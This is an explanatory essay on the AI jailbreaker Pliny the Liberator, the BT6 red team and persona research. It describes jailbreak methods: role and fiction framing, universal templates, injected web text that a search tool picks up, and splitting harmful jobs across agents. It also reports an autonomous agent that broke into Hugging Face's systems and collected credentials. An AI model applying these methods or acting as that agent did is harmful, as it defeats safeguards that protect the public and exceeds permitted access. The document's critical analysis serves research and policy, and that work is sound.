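# Pliny the Liberator: public jailbreaking of AI models and the view of models as changeable personas

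## Who is Pliny the Liberator, and what have they done?

Pliny the Liberator is a pseudonymous hacker of AI systems who posts on X as @elder_plinius. When a company releases a new language model, Pliny often publishes, within hours or days, screenshots of the model producing material its developer meant it to refuse, such as drug recipes, malware and obscene songs. They call this liberating the model. Since 2023 they have also built a large online community of people who do the same, published a collection of their prompts, and begun leading BT6, a group of security specialists who attack AI products for paying clients.

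The name honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who sailed towards the eruption of Vesuvius and died there. When VentureBeat (2024) interviewed them by direct message in May 2024, they still went by Pliny the Prompter, and said that they had started about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before. That would mean they started around August 2023, but VentureBeat also reports that Pliny opened their community in May of that year, and Pliny recalls that its first members found them through earlier posts about hacking prompts. They therefore probably started in the first half of 2023.

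### How a chatbot refuses, and how a jailbreak gets round it

A chatbot begins as a base model, which a company trains only to continue text, using a large part of what people have put on the internet. That text includes racist screeds and instructions for weapons. Developers filter out most of the worst material beforehand, but the model still learns from some of it, as Science News explains in *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* The company then trains the model further to act as a helpful assistant and decline certain requests. This refusal training changes what the model tends to answer but leaves much of what it learned in place. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, compares the training to putting a pleasant mask on "something that's really huge and scary".

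Developers put further safeguards around the trained model. The system prompt contains standing instructions, placed before the user's message, that can mark topics as off limits. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison has explained on his blog that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes rules for which kinds of content are permitted and forbidden, generates artificial training examples from those rules, and trains its classifiers on the examples. The classifier then scores an answer piece by piece as the chatbot produces it, and can cut it off before it is finished. Companies also monitor accounts and limit who may use their strongest models.

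A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. The user changes nothing inside the model and needs no special access; Pliny says they work through ordinary chat windows about 99% of the time. A jailbreak prompt usually puts the forbidden request inside a role, a fiction or an unusual format that the refusal training did not prepare the model for. There are endless ways to do this, which is why Pliny thinks attackers have the advantage.

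Pliny specialises in universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unblock a wide range of forbidden outputs, whereas some jailbreaks produce only one forbidden answer. On *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Pliny called universal jailbreaks "skeleton keys". John V, who leads BT6 with Pliny and also appeared on the episode, distinguished Pliny's "hard" style, a template into which a user can insert any request, from "soft" jailbreaks, which approach the forbidden subject slowly over many turns of conversation.

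Whether a jailbreak is "universal" matters in disputes with companies, because a universal jailbreak gives anyone who has it access to most of what the model knows, rather than exposing a single gap as a narrow one does. When the US government objected to a bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company answered, in a statement that Willison reprints, that it had seen evidence only of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The distinction is not always clear. In an earlier public challenge, Anthropic asked for one jailbreak that worked on all eight of its questions, and Pliny objected that it was unclear what "one jailbreak" meant when the inputs changed from question to question and the conversation ran over several turns.

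In 2024, Pliny said the hardest products to jailbreak were those that accept only voice and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4o was among the easiest. This is roughly what one would expect, because refusal training is part of the model that the prompt manipulates, while an external filter has to be bypassed separately.

### BASI, L1B3RT4S and BT6

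Pliny's community meets on a Discord server named BASI PROMPT1NG. It began with a handful of Twitter friends who dared one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom chatbots and made up games of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Pliny told VentureBeat that the purpose was to teach prompting and jailbreaking, and ultimately to bring about a "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which is presumably where the server's name comes from.

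In December 2025 John V put the server's membership at close to 40,000. When a host of the podcast wondered how many members only read, John V gave no number and said instead that several AI security start-ups copy the server's conversations to build their products. The server also runs competitions with small prizes, and Pliny requires outside partners to publish any data that results. HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking contest, accepted that condition for a track named after Pliny. Members also post material that isn't research. VentureBeat found pictures there of the singer Taylor Swift drinking, which members had got from an image generator that was supposed to refuse pictures of public figures.

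L1B3RT4S, the Latin word for liberty with digits in place of some letters, is Pliny's collection of jailbreak prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. SourceForge describes it as more an archive of prompt experiments than a piece of software. It contains text to paste into a chatbot, with no program to run. By September 2025 it had 12,818 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a project, according to SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S by elder-plinius*. By January 2026 it had about 17,000, according to SourcePulse's *Jailbreaks-GPT-Gemini-deepseek- by ShadowHackrs*, which lists it beside a rival collection. Stars measure attention, and the collection keeps them even if its prompts stop working.

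Pliny believes that developers train their models against the collection. Pliny's prompts carry a decorative signature, and Pliny thinks that the more a company trains on them, the more strongly its model learns the signature. Pliny says the signature has appeared in WhatsApp messages that had nothing to do with jailbreaking. Pliny has also released OBLITERATUS, a tool for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

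BT6 is the professional side of Pliny's work. The group does contract work, including red teaming, as Pliny was already doing in 2024. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, BT6 had 28 members in two cohorts in December 2025 and vets candidates on skill and integrity. A few months later, the group's own web page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, counted 27 active members. Unlike Pliny, many members work under their own names. John V mentioned Jason Haddix, Ads Dawson and Joey Melo, who came from Pangea, an AI security company that CrowdStrike bought. By May 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly had announced that he had joined, according to PulseAugur's *AI advances in security, healthcare, and autonomous agents show growing capabilities*.

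On its site, BT6 compares itself to the US Navy's SEAL Team 6 and claims more than 160 years of combined experience, over 4,000 reported vulnerabilities, and work for several leading AI laboratories. It doesn't name the laboratories, and the figures are its own. Besides chatbots, its services cover poisoned training data, software agents that infect one another, hijacked robots, and tests of whether a model would help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon.

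Pliny said they want contracts in which BT6 looks for security holes in the whole system around a model. For example, an agent that knows a customer's credit card number might leak it through a tool the client has connected to it. BT6 then advises the client to repair the surrounding software before considering retraining the model. It tries to avoid what Pliny calls "lobotomization", training that in their view dulls a model's abilities and personality to make it refuse requests.

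The other condition is openness, though public accounts differ on how strict it is. According to the episode notes, BT6 has no interest in work whose data it cannot publish. On the recording itself, John V was less strict. He said some companies withdraw an invitation when BT6 asks to publish, and that the group will sign a secrecy clause if the alternative is never getting access to the newest system. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. On its site, BT6 promises clients "total discretion". So the group strongly prefers open data but takes closed contracts when the system is interesting enough.

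### The record of jailbreaks

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny posted a prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the prompt got the model to write explicit lyrics and to attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray image, which it otherwise declined to do. OpenAI patched the prompt. Pliny responded that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched any of their jailbreaks. They said that when people told them one had stopped working, retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words revived it.

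Later that month, Pliny used OpenAI's own editor for custom chatbots to build "GODMODE GPT", a version of ChatGPT on OpenAI's website with the jailbreak built in. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reported that the chatbot swore freely and gave instructions for napalm, and that OpenAI removed it within hours. The removal is good evidence that the safeguards had failed, though not that the napalm instructions were correct. The company's own actions confirm this case more clearly than any other here. Pliny said at the time that providers had sent them warnings but never banned them, though OpenAI later banned their account.

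In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Pliny announced a jailbreak on 6 August, listing methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware among the results. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported the announcement alongside OpenAI's account of its testing. OpenAI had found that the models resisted jailbreaks about as well as its earlier o4-mini on standard benchmarks, including StrongReject. Its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and judged that the models were below the company's high-risk thresholds. OpenAI also launched a $500,000 red-teaming contest with the release.

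The post is compatible with those scores. A benchmark measures how a model does against a fixed set of attacks, while Pliny needs only one attack that works and can keep inventing new ones until one does. One of the Latent Space hosts gave a similar example, recalling that GPT-5.1 came out with a refusal score of around 92% and that Pliny broke it in about a day. Both numbers can be right, but a company that advertises the refusal score as protection against a determined person is misreading its own test.

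Pliny used a different method to get Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce filthy rap lyrics. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, traced the result to material that Pliny had planted online for the model's search tool to find. Models use such tools to look up what happened after their training ended. Commenters said they had repeated the trick with other models. Although the output was trivial, the case is more troubling than most of the others because it suggests that a third party could steer someone else's conversation with a model by planting text on the web.

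Pliny has continued to announce jailbreaks in 2026. In June they claimed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that the model's block on cyberattacks failed within days, while Bansal's *Pliny the Liberator Claims Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak via Multi-Agent Prompting* reports that Anthropic denied Pliny had got past its core classifiers. In July Pliny announced jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, and held back a universal jailbreak. BT6 claims that Pliny breaks every leading model within hours of release. Timestamps support this for GPT-4o, but the claim about every model rests on the group's word.

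### What a posted jailbreak proves

A typical post by Pliny contains a triumphant announcement, a list of forbidden topics and a few screenshots. Such a post can show that the safeguards failed, at least once, to block something the developer wanted to stop. The claim is much stronger when Pliny also publishes the prompt, as they did with GPT-4o, because other people can try it. If they publish only the output, readers have to rely on Pliny's honesty and choice of examples.

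The posts usually come without a success rate. Pliny's remark about retries implies that some attempts fail, but the screenshots show only the successes. A proper test would put the same few requests to each model, perhaps ten times each, and grade every answer for how harmful it was. Small changes can greatly affect the rate. Willison reports an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a slight change in the style of the attack texts, hardly noticeable to a human reader, cut average success from 61% to 10%. A screenshot of one success would not show that difference. A 10% rate may be enough for a patient attacker, since trying again takes almost no effort. A low rate matters more where the company watches for repeated attempts and closes accounts.

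Jailbroken output may also be wrong. Anyone can see that a model has written an obscene song, but it takes a chemist or a test machine to tell whether a drug recipe or a piece of malware would work, because language models can produce convincing nonsense. GPT-4o's reading of an X-ray showed that the model no longer refused the request, but not that the diagnosis was correct.

A jailbreak's uplift is what it lets someone do that they could not do with tools they already had. Instructions for a Molotov cocktail provide almost none. In June 2026, Anthropic compared the jailbreak that had alarmed the government, which was not Pliny's, with what other public models could do. It found that the bypass had produced a small number of minor, already known software flaws, and reported that other public models could find them without a bypass. Pliny's posts seldom include a similar comparison. Claims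 about nerve agents or biological weapons, where uplift would matter most, are also the hardest to establish in public because nobody can responsibly publish the evidence.

Some people in the field think Pliny's exploits are overhyped. Daily News' *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises criticism from a Reddit user who claims to work on model safeguards at a very large cloud company. The user calls the exploits "slop" and says Pliny relies on old, basic tricks, such as padding the prompt and swapping characters, that safety teams easily counter. They say the output is often either made-up code or facts available through a search engine. They also worry that the publicity frightens the public, and that frightened lawmakers may restrict open models.

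Pliny would agree with part of this, having told Latent Space that writing jailbreaks is 99% intuition and that technical knowledge helps only a little. But a simple trick that works reflects worse on the safeguard than on the person who used it. If a well-known technique jailbreaks a flagship model on launch day, the developer has left a known weakness unfixed. OpenAI's record also casts doubt on the claim that safety teams deal with such techniques easily. Pliny announced a launch-day jailbreak of GPT-4o in May 2024 and another of gpt-oss fifteen months later. OpenAI could patch GPT-4o because it ran on the company's own servers, but it couldn't recall gpt-oss weights that people had already downloaded.

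The complaint about invented code and searchable facts is much harder to answer, and more screenshots will not help. Daily News reports no test supporting the critic either, so for now it is one person's impression against another's. Pliny could settle much of the dispute with little effort by stating how many attempts each success took and letting a specialist privately check a sample of the answers.

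## What do Pliny and BT6 want, and do their arguments hold?

Some of Pliny's reasons are personal. They told VentureBeat in 2024 that being told they can't do something motivates them, and that each new jailbreak feels like a victory over the researchers and money on the other side. They also hoped to show the public what models can do and to open up harmless uses such as humour, songs and financial analysis. By December 2025 they described larger aims, telling Latent Space that liberation was central to everything they did. They saw their work as part of alignment, the effort to make very capable AI act as people intend. They also said they weren't in it for money, because even slightly bad incentives could be fatal once AI development speeds up.

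Pliny and BT6 make four separate claims in the two interviews. The first is that information should be free, and so should the minds of people who think with AI. The second is that removing models' "chains" makes a later conflict with sentient AI less likely. The third is that safeguards inside a model are theatre, because they stop no determined attacker and make the model worse. The fourth is that real safety work belongs in the systems around the model and in the physical world, and that its data should be open. Someone could easily accept the argument for open data and reject the claim about chains.

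### Free information and free minds

"It's about our minds too," Pliny said on the podcast. They expect people and models to grow so close that the freedom of each will affect the other's. The worry makes sense even without this prediction, because a person who does most of their reading and drafting with a chatbot may gradually stop thinking about whatever the chatbot won't discuss.

There is some evidence for it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, compared what models said about different governments and leaders. The models were more likely to support permissive governments, and more likely to say people should not protest against restrictive ones. Someone living under a restrictive government could not notice this from their own conversations. Asking the model for its reasons would not help much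 either. The Board warns that models explain themselves confidently, but these explanations offer at most clues about the training behind an answer.

A jailbreak is a poor remedy for this, however, because it changes the answer only for users who know how to do it. If the slant comes from the model's training text, there may be no refusal to bypass. Published comparisons like the Board's can reach far more people, and they give companies something specific to correct.

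The free-speech argument is also much stronger for some items in Pliny's posts than for others. The posts present both lyrics and nerve agents as signs of liberation, but the argument supports only the lyrics. An adult can reasonably object when a company withholds an obscene song or a political opinion. But helping someone fix a particular bomb is closer to helping build it than to sharing an idea. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

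### Would unchained models be friendlier?

Pliny told VentureBeat that removing the chains would reduce the chance of an "adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI". They didn't explain why, but presumably they think a mind will come to resent people who confine it.

This argument assumes a lot. Some future AI would have to be sentient, refusing requests would have to frustrate something it wants, and the grievance would have to last. A single chat normally leaves no trace in the model, though text posted online can enter the training data of later models, as Pliny believes their signature has. A later model could learn in this way how people treated earlier ones, but it would learn about the jailbreaks as well as the restrictions.

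The assumption about frustration is the weakest. Training shaped both a model's tendency to answer and its tendency to decline, and Pliny gives no reason to regard only the first as the model's own. If models do have wishes, a refusal is some of the most direct evidence of them, and a jailbreak overrides that refusal. When a Latent Space host compared Pliny's methods to giving the model ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew, Pliny agreed and called the result "steered chaos". They also speak of forming a bond with a model, but somebody seriously worried about offending a sentient being would want to know what it preferred before jailbreaking it. Pliny sensibly claims that people should take care over how they treat AI systems that might have feelings, but that doesn't require jailbreaking them.

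A conflict doesn't require sentience either, because software can do damage whether or not it feels anything. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its internal systems, collected login credentials and carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that the agent came from OpenAI's own evaluations. It is hard to see how fewer restraints would have prevented the break-in. John V seems to accept that models can do harm, since he said that BT6 tries to protect the public from rogue models as well as models from bad actors.

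### Are safeguards security theatre?

One of the podcast's hosts introduced the phrase "security theater", comparing guardrails to airport pat-downs. The episode notes then used it to sum up the guests' position. Pliny said the defenders are "fighting against infinity", and compared a model to an endless library in which the company keeps closing sections and visitors keep finding longer ladders.

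The record supports a modest version of this argument. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute describes his team's two years of testing models with most of the leading companies. He counts a jailbreak as universal only if it consistently produces accurate help with a harmful process that takes many exchanges. His team still broke every frontier model it tested. In July 2026 the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Companies don't claim perfection, and Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows for some that will take a long time to patch.

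But Davies also reports that dedicated engineering has made attacks significantly harder. A safeguard that only a skilled team can beat still stops people who don't have one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount earlier research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. That is damning for those two models, but it also suggests that some safeguards are much better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all of them are theatre. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, so defenders don't have to block an endless supply of jailbreaks one at a time.

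Pliny's argument for public jailbreaking depends on patching being at least partly effective. In the 2024 interview, they defended the practice as a service to the companies because it finds harmful weaknesses in time to patch them, but they also called guardrails "relatively fruitless". If patching works well enough to make jailbreaking a public service, then guardrails aren't fruitless. If it doesn't, Pliny's posts can still inform the public, but they don't provide the service to companies that Pliny claims.

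Pliny has a better argument in saying that a seasoned attacker will quickly switch to another model. Anthropic made nearly the same point about the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026, in the statement that Willison reprints, and its draft scale builds the idea in. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much uplift it gives an attacker;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
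- how easily an attacker could find it.

A jailbreak that scores zero for uplift gets the lowest rating, and the grading stops there. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous then if it could find the flaw when no other tool could. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

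So the switching argument holds for anything that a less guarded model does just as well. It fails for tasks that only the strongest model can do, and for such a model Anthropic says it wants to block even the search for software flaws. According to the podcast notes, open-source models are "right behind", so any such lead will run out. A safeguard is still useful for a limited time, since even a few months give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

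Criminals don't act as if they could switch to unguarded models without losing anything. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records discussions and offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on Telegram. A Russian-language user boasted on a dark-web forum of bypassing Fable 5's system prompt one day after the model's release. ZeroFox sells security services, and the boast doesn't prove that the bypass worked. Still, people would have little reason to advertise jailbreaks for guarded models if unguarded ones served just as well. The same evidence is uncomfortable for the companies, because it shows that people are trying hard to get past their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their work.

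Guardrails can also make models less useful to ordinary users. Pliny said that companies which care less about guardrails seem to get better benchmark scores for the size of their models. Pliny gave no figures, and such companies may differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that its classifiers keep a "safety margin", blocking many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It expects to block a large fraction even of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which hurts defenders who need that work done.

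This loss differs from the one Pliny calls lobotomization, though. Pliny counts classifiers among the causes of lobotomization, but a classifier stops an answer without altering the model that wrote it. Training can be selective too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains over the previous Opus model in coding, computer use, mathematics and scientific reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* says the model is nonetheless weaker than Anthropic's strongest model at hacking and biological threats, partly because the company avoided the relevant training. This deliberately reduces capability in the areas where misuse would be worst. A prompt that gets round a refusal can't simply supply skill the model never acquired.

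### Safety in the system and in "meat space"

Pliny distinguishes security, which means closing holes in the systems that use a model, from safety, which Pliny thinks should be worked on in "meat space", the physical world. In their view, companies have spoiled the word "safety" by pursuing safety in latent space, the model's internal representation of what it has learned. John V argued that every tool a company connects to a model, such as email or a browser, gives an attacker another way in, which is why BT6 prefers to repair the surrounding system first.

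This is good advice for a business whose agent handles customers' data. If the agent cannot reach a credit card number, no prompt will make it leak one. The advice is much less useful when the attacker is the customer. Someone who uses a chatbot to write ransomware runs their own system and doesn't want to secure it. The company that provides the model can still refuse the request, monitor the account or close it, but Pliny tends to dismiss these measures.

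One of Pliny's examples shows both the strength and the limits of their view. They said a single jailbroken model can divide a malicious job among other AI agents, so that each piece looks innocent to the agent that does it. They compared this to engineers who each build one part of a pyramid without learning about its secret chamber. John V said Pliny had described the danger publicly about eleven months before Anthropic reported an attack of this kind that used its Claude Code tool. Refusal training can't easily catch a plan that no single agent sees. Monitoring a whole account might catch it, but the AI company has to do the monitoring, since the attacker controls everything else.

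Pliny didn't say what safety work in the physical world would involve. For chemical weapons, it could include controls on ingredients and equipment, which would still work even if every model answered every question. A cyberattack takes place entirely in software, so it has no physical stage to control. In practice, the two sides are closer than the talk of theatre suggests. Most of Anthropic's safeguards are already outside the model, and Pliny and John V favour mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a model works internally.

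### Open data and open prompts

Pliny argues that no company employs enough researchers to explore everything a model might do, so companies depend on outsiders and owe them the resulting data. Pliny refused to continue with Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge of February 2025 unless the company published the data, and still refused after it added a bounty. HackAPrompt agreed to the same condition for its Pliny track. Pliny says that data was released, and remembers that there was a lot of it but not how much. This is the clearest case of BT6's leaders getting the openness they ask for, and the release gave other researchers attacks to study that would otherwise have belonged to the organisers.

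Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that companies should share far more, and want them to exchange jailbreak data and defences routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. But they would host the data securely and keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, while letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. Pliny, by contrast, wants "the common people" to have the tools. Open data helps both small defenders and small attackers more than a confidential exchange between large companies does.

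Publishing system prompts is easier to defend. Pliny collects these hidden instructions behind commercial chatbots in a public archive called CL4R1T4S, after the Latin for clarity. The instructions can affect what a chatbot recommends or avoids, so users have a fair interest in reading them. Anthropic seems to agree, since it publishes its own system prompts, says that getting Claude to reveal one isn't a cybersecurity risk, and does not intend to prevent it.

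An extracted prompt may be wrong, because a model can invent convincing instructions. Readers can check it if the company publishes the official prompt. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, linked to both Pliny's version and Anthropic's official one so that readers could compare them. SecurityWeek described Pliny's alleged system prompt for Fable 5 as covering personality, tone, classifiers and the logic of refusals, but VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed it was authentic. Until a company confirms a prompt, or several people independently extract the same text, an entry in the archive is best treated as a lead to check.

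### The jailbreak Pliny kept back

On 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak that they said worked on every model they had tested. They did not publish it, saying they feared further model bans. The fear was plausible, since a reported jailbreak had led the US government to suspend Fable 5 the month before, and members of Congress from both parties had responded to the Hugging Face breach within 48 hours with an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

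Withholding the prompt is in tension with the "radical transparency" that BT6 professes, but it doesn't quite contradict what Pliny had said earlier. On the podcast they accepted that open data could be released after a delay and that some of it could be kept from a direct enemy. The stated reason is more awkward, because Pliny was protecting access to the models and did not say that criminals might use the technique. Their view that safeguards are theatre implies that publication would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But if the technique really opens every leading model, Pliny was right to withhold it because criminals could use it, a risk Pliny has spent years playing down.

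Telling the companies privately, the obvious alternative, was not easy in the summer of 2026. Ten days after the announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks required secrecy agreements, and it was unclear whether these allowed a researcher to tell a second company about a technique that affected both. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper had once sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

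One reporting channel, Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, came close to meeting BT6's terms. It paid nothing, but it accepted reports from anyone and required no secrecy agreement. Researchers could report the same technique to other companies, and publish once they had agreed the timing with Anthropic. That month university researchers had also released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

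It is not publicly known whether Pliny used either route. As of early December 2026, no independent test of the jailbreak was publicly known, and no company had announced a fix for it. The only public support for the claim that it works on every model is therefore Pliny's own word. Pliny could have the claim tested without releasing the prompt by demonstrating the jailbreak privately to a body such as the AI Security Institute.

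## Is a chatbot a character that a user can change?

When Pliny talks of liberating a model, they imply that something inside it is being held back. Many researchers instead see a chatbot as a character, or persona, that a language model usually plays because of its training. On this view, a user jailbreaks the model by changing the conversation enough to get it to play a different character. Experiments support much of this view, which helps explain why refusal training fails so often but gives much less support to the idea of liberation.

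### One model, many voices

A base model estimates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This task doesn't favour any one voice. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, the model has to sound like Obama. To continue a story about two rival colleagues, it has to keep track of what each knows and wants.

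*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a developer turns a language model into a chatbot. The developer writes a short script, hidden from the user, that introduces a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The user's message goes at the end, and the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly say. Companies also train the model further, rewarding answers that suit the assistant, until this persona becomes the default.

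But the user's messages also add to the script's description of the character, and together they can outweigh what the company wrote. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue machines are stock figures in the fiction that models learn from. When a conversation begins to resemble one of those stories, the model is likely to continue it as the matching character.

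The best-known source of this view is *Simulators* (2022), an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. GPT models would play characters with opposite goals equally readily, so they were a poor fit for the usual theoretical picture of advanced AI as an agent with a goal. janus called the model a "simulator" and its characters "simulacra", and compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but don't share anyone's aims. janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own. If that is right, a model that knows enough to predict a harmful character can also play one.

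*Janus' Simulators*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, retells an example from Janus's essay. A user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model already had the knowledge, but the first prompt didn't lead it to continue in a clever voice.

Shanahan and colleagues took up janus's idea and compared the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. They used the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't usually settle on one. It only keeps its answers consistent with each other, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a conversation is compatible with many characters at any moment, and each new line rules some of them out. On this view, a jailbreak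 adds lines that make the cautious assistant unlikely to be the character speaking.

### janus, the whisperers and Pliny

janus reached these ideas through long practice. *Janus*, a half-joking profile on the website of the writer Gwern, credits them with hundreds of hours of interaction with GPT-3 and with creating Loom. This is a tool that displays alternative continuations of a text as a branching tree, so that a user can follow one branch, go back and try another. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes an attempt to have the model write Loom's documentation. The text broke down into the word "and" over and over, and then carried on as an essay about language models, a kind of document in which such gibberish might well appear.

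According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of janus's posts, this work shows the value of getting deeply involved with what one studies, because the older theories predated GPT. A loose circle known as "LLM whisperers" now works in a similar way, holding long, exploratory conversations with models, often about the models themselves. Many of them think that models may have something like inner lives. They tend to dislike heavy assistant training, which they believe reduces a rich range of characters to one. They also think that a user's manner affects how well a model works for that user.

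Pliny similarly describes jailbreaking as mostly intuition and "forming a bond". They had already listed strong intuition among their most useful assets in VentureBeat's 2024 *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. On the Latent Space podcast, they said that the nature of models is obvious to people who spend "hours and hours a day actually interacting with these entities". They accepted that the chatbot assistant is useful for some tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet, but thought most users would prefer a more liberated model. The Stack calls Pliny a "self-styled agent whisperer".

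The two practices have different aims, though. Pliny keeps probing until the model produces a particular output, while a whisperer's conversation may have no target. Anyone can also use one of Pliny's templates without being familiar with the model. John V's slow, "soft" jailbreaks are closer to the whisperers' style. Pliny mostly attacks finished commercial chatbots, whereas janus's early work was with base models.

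It is unclear whether janus and Pliny have influenced each other. Gwern's profile of janus doesn't mention Pliny, and janus's name doesn't come up in the Latent Space interview. The two may have talked on X, where both are active, but they have no known shared project. For now, there is a resemblance between them but no good reason to call Pliny a follower of janus.

### Looking for the persona inside the model

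To find out whether "persona" is just a convenient metaphor or corresponds to something inside a model, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains one method, called persona vectors. Researchers start with a plain-language description of a trait, collect activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

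Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) highlights their finding that the same vectors respond to system prompts, examples in the conversation and further training. This suggests that a user typing a prompt and a developer retraining the model affect some of the same internal representations.

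In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the activations for each role and calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

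The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the other roles. When they pushed two base models along this axis, the models became more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to claim a spiritual purpose. Assistant training therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the base model has already learned.

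The same team tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it, covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time without the persona, and between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time with it. Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question, but steered it towards something harmless.

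This is strong evidence that a change of character can defeat refusal training. It doesn't measure Pliny's success, because the personas were in the system prompt, which users of an ordinary chat window can't edit. The three models tested are also much weaker than the ones Pliny now attacks.

A model can leave its usual persona even when no one is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the user. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant persona, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI moved them well away from it. This result fits Pliny's remark about spreadsheets and the whisperers' belief that their way of talking brings out something different.

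The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So a long conversation doesn't seem to gradually weaken the persona. A slow jailbreak may work because the earlier turns lead naturally to a message that would have looked out of place at the start.

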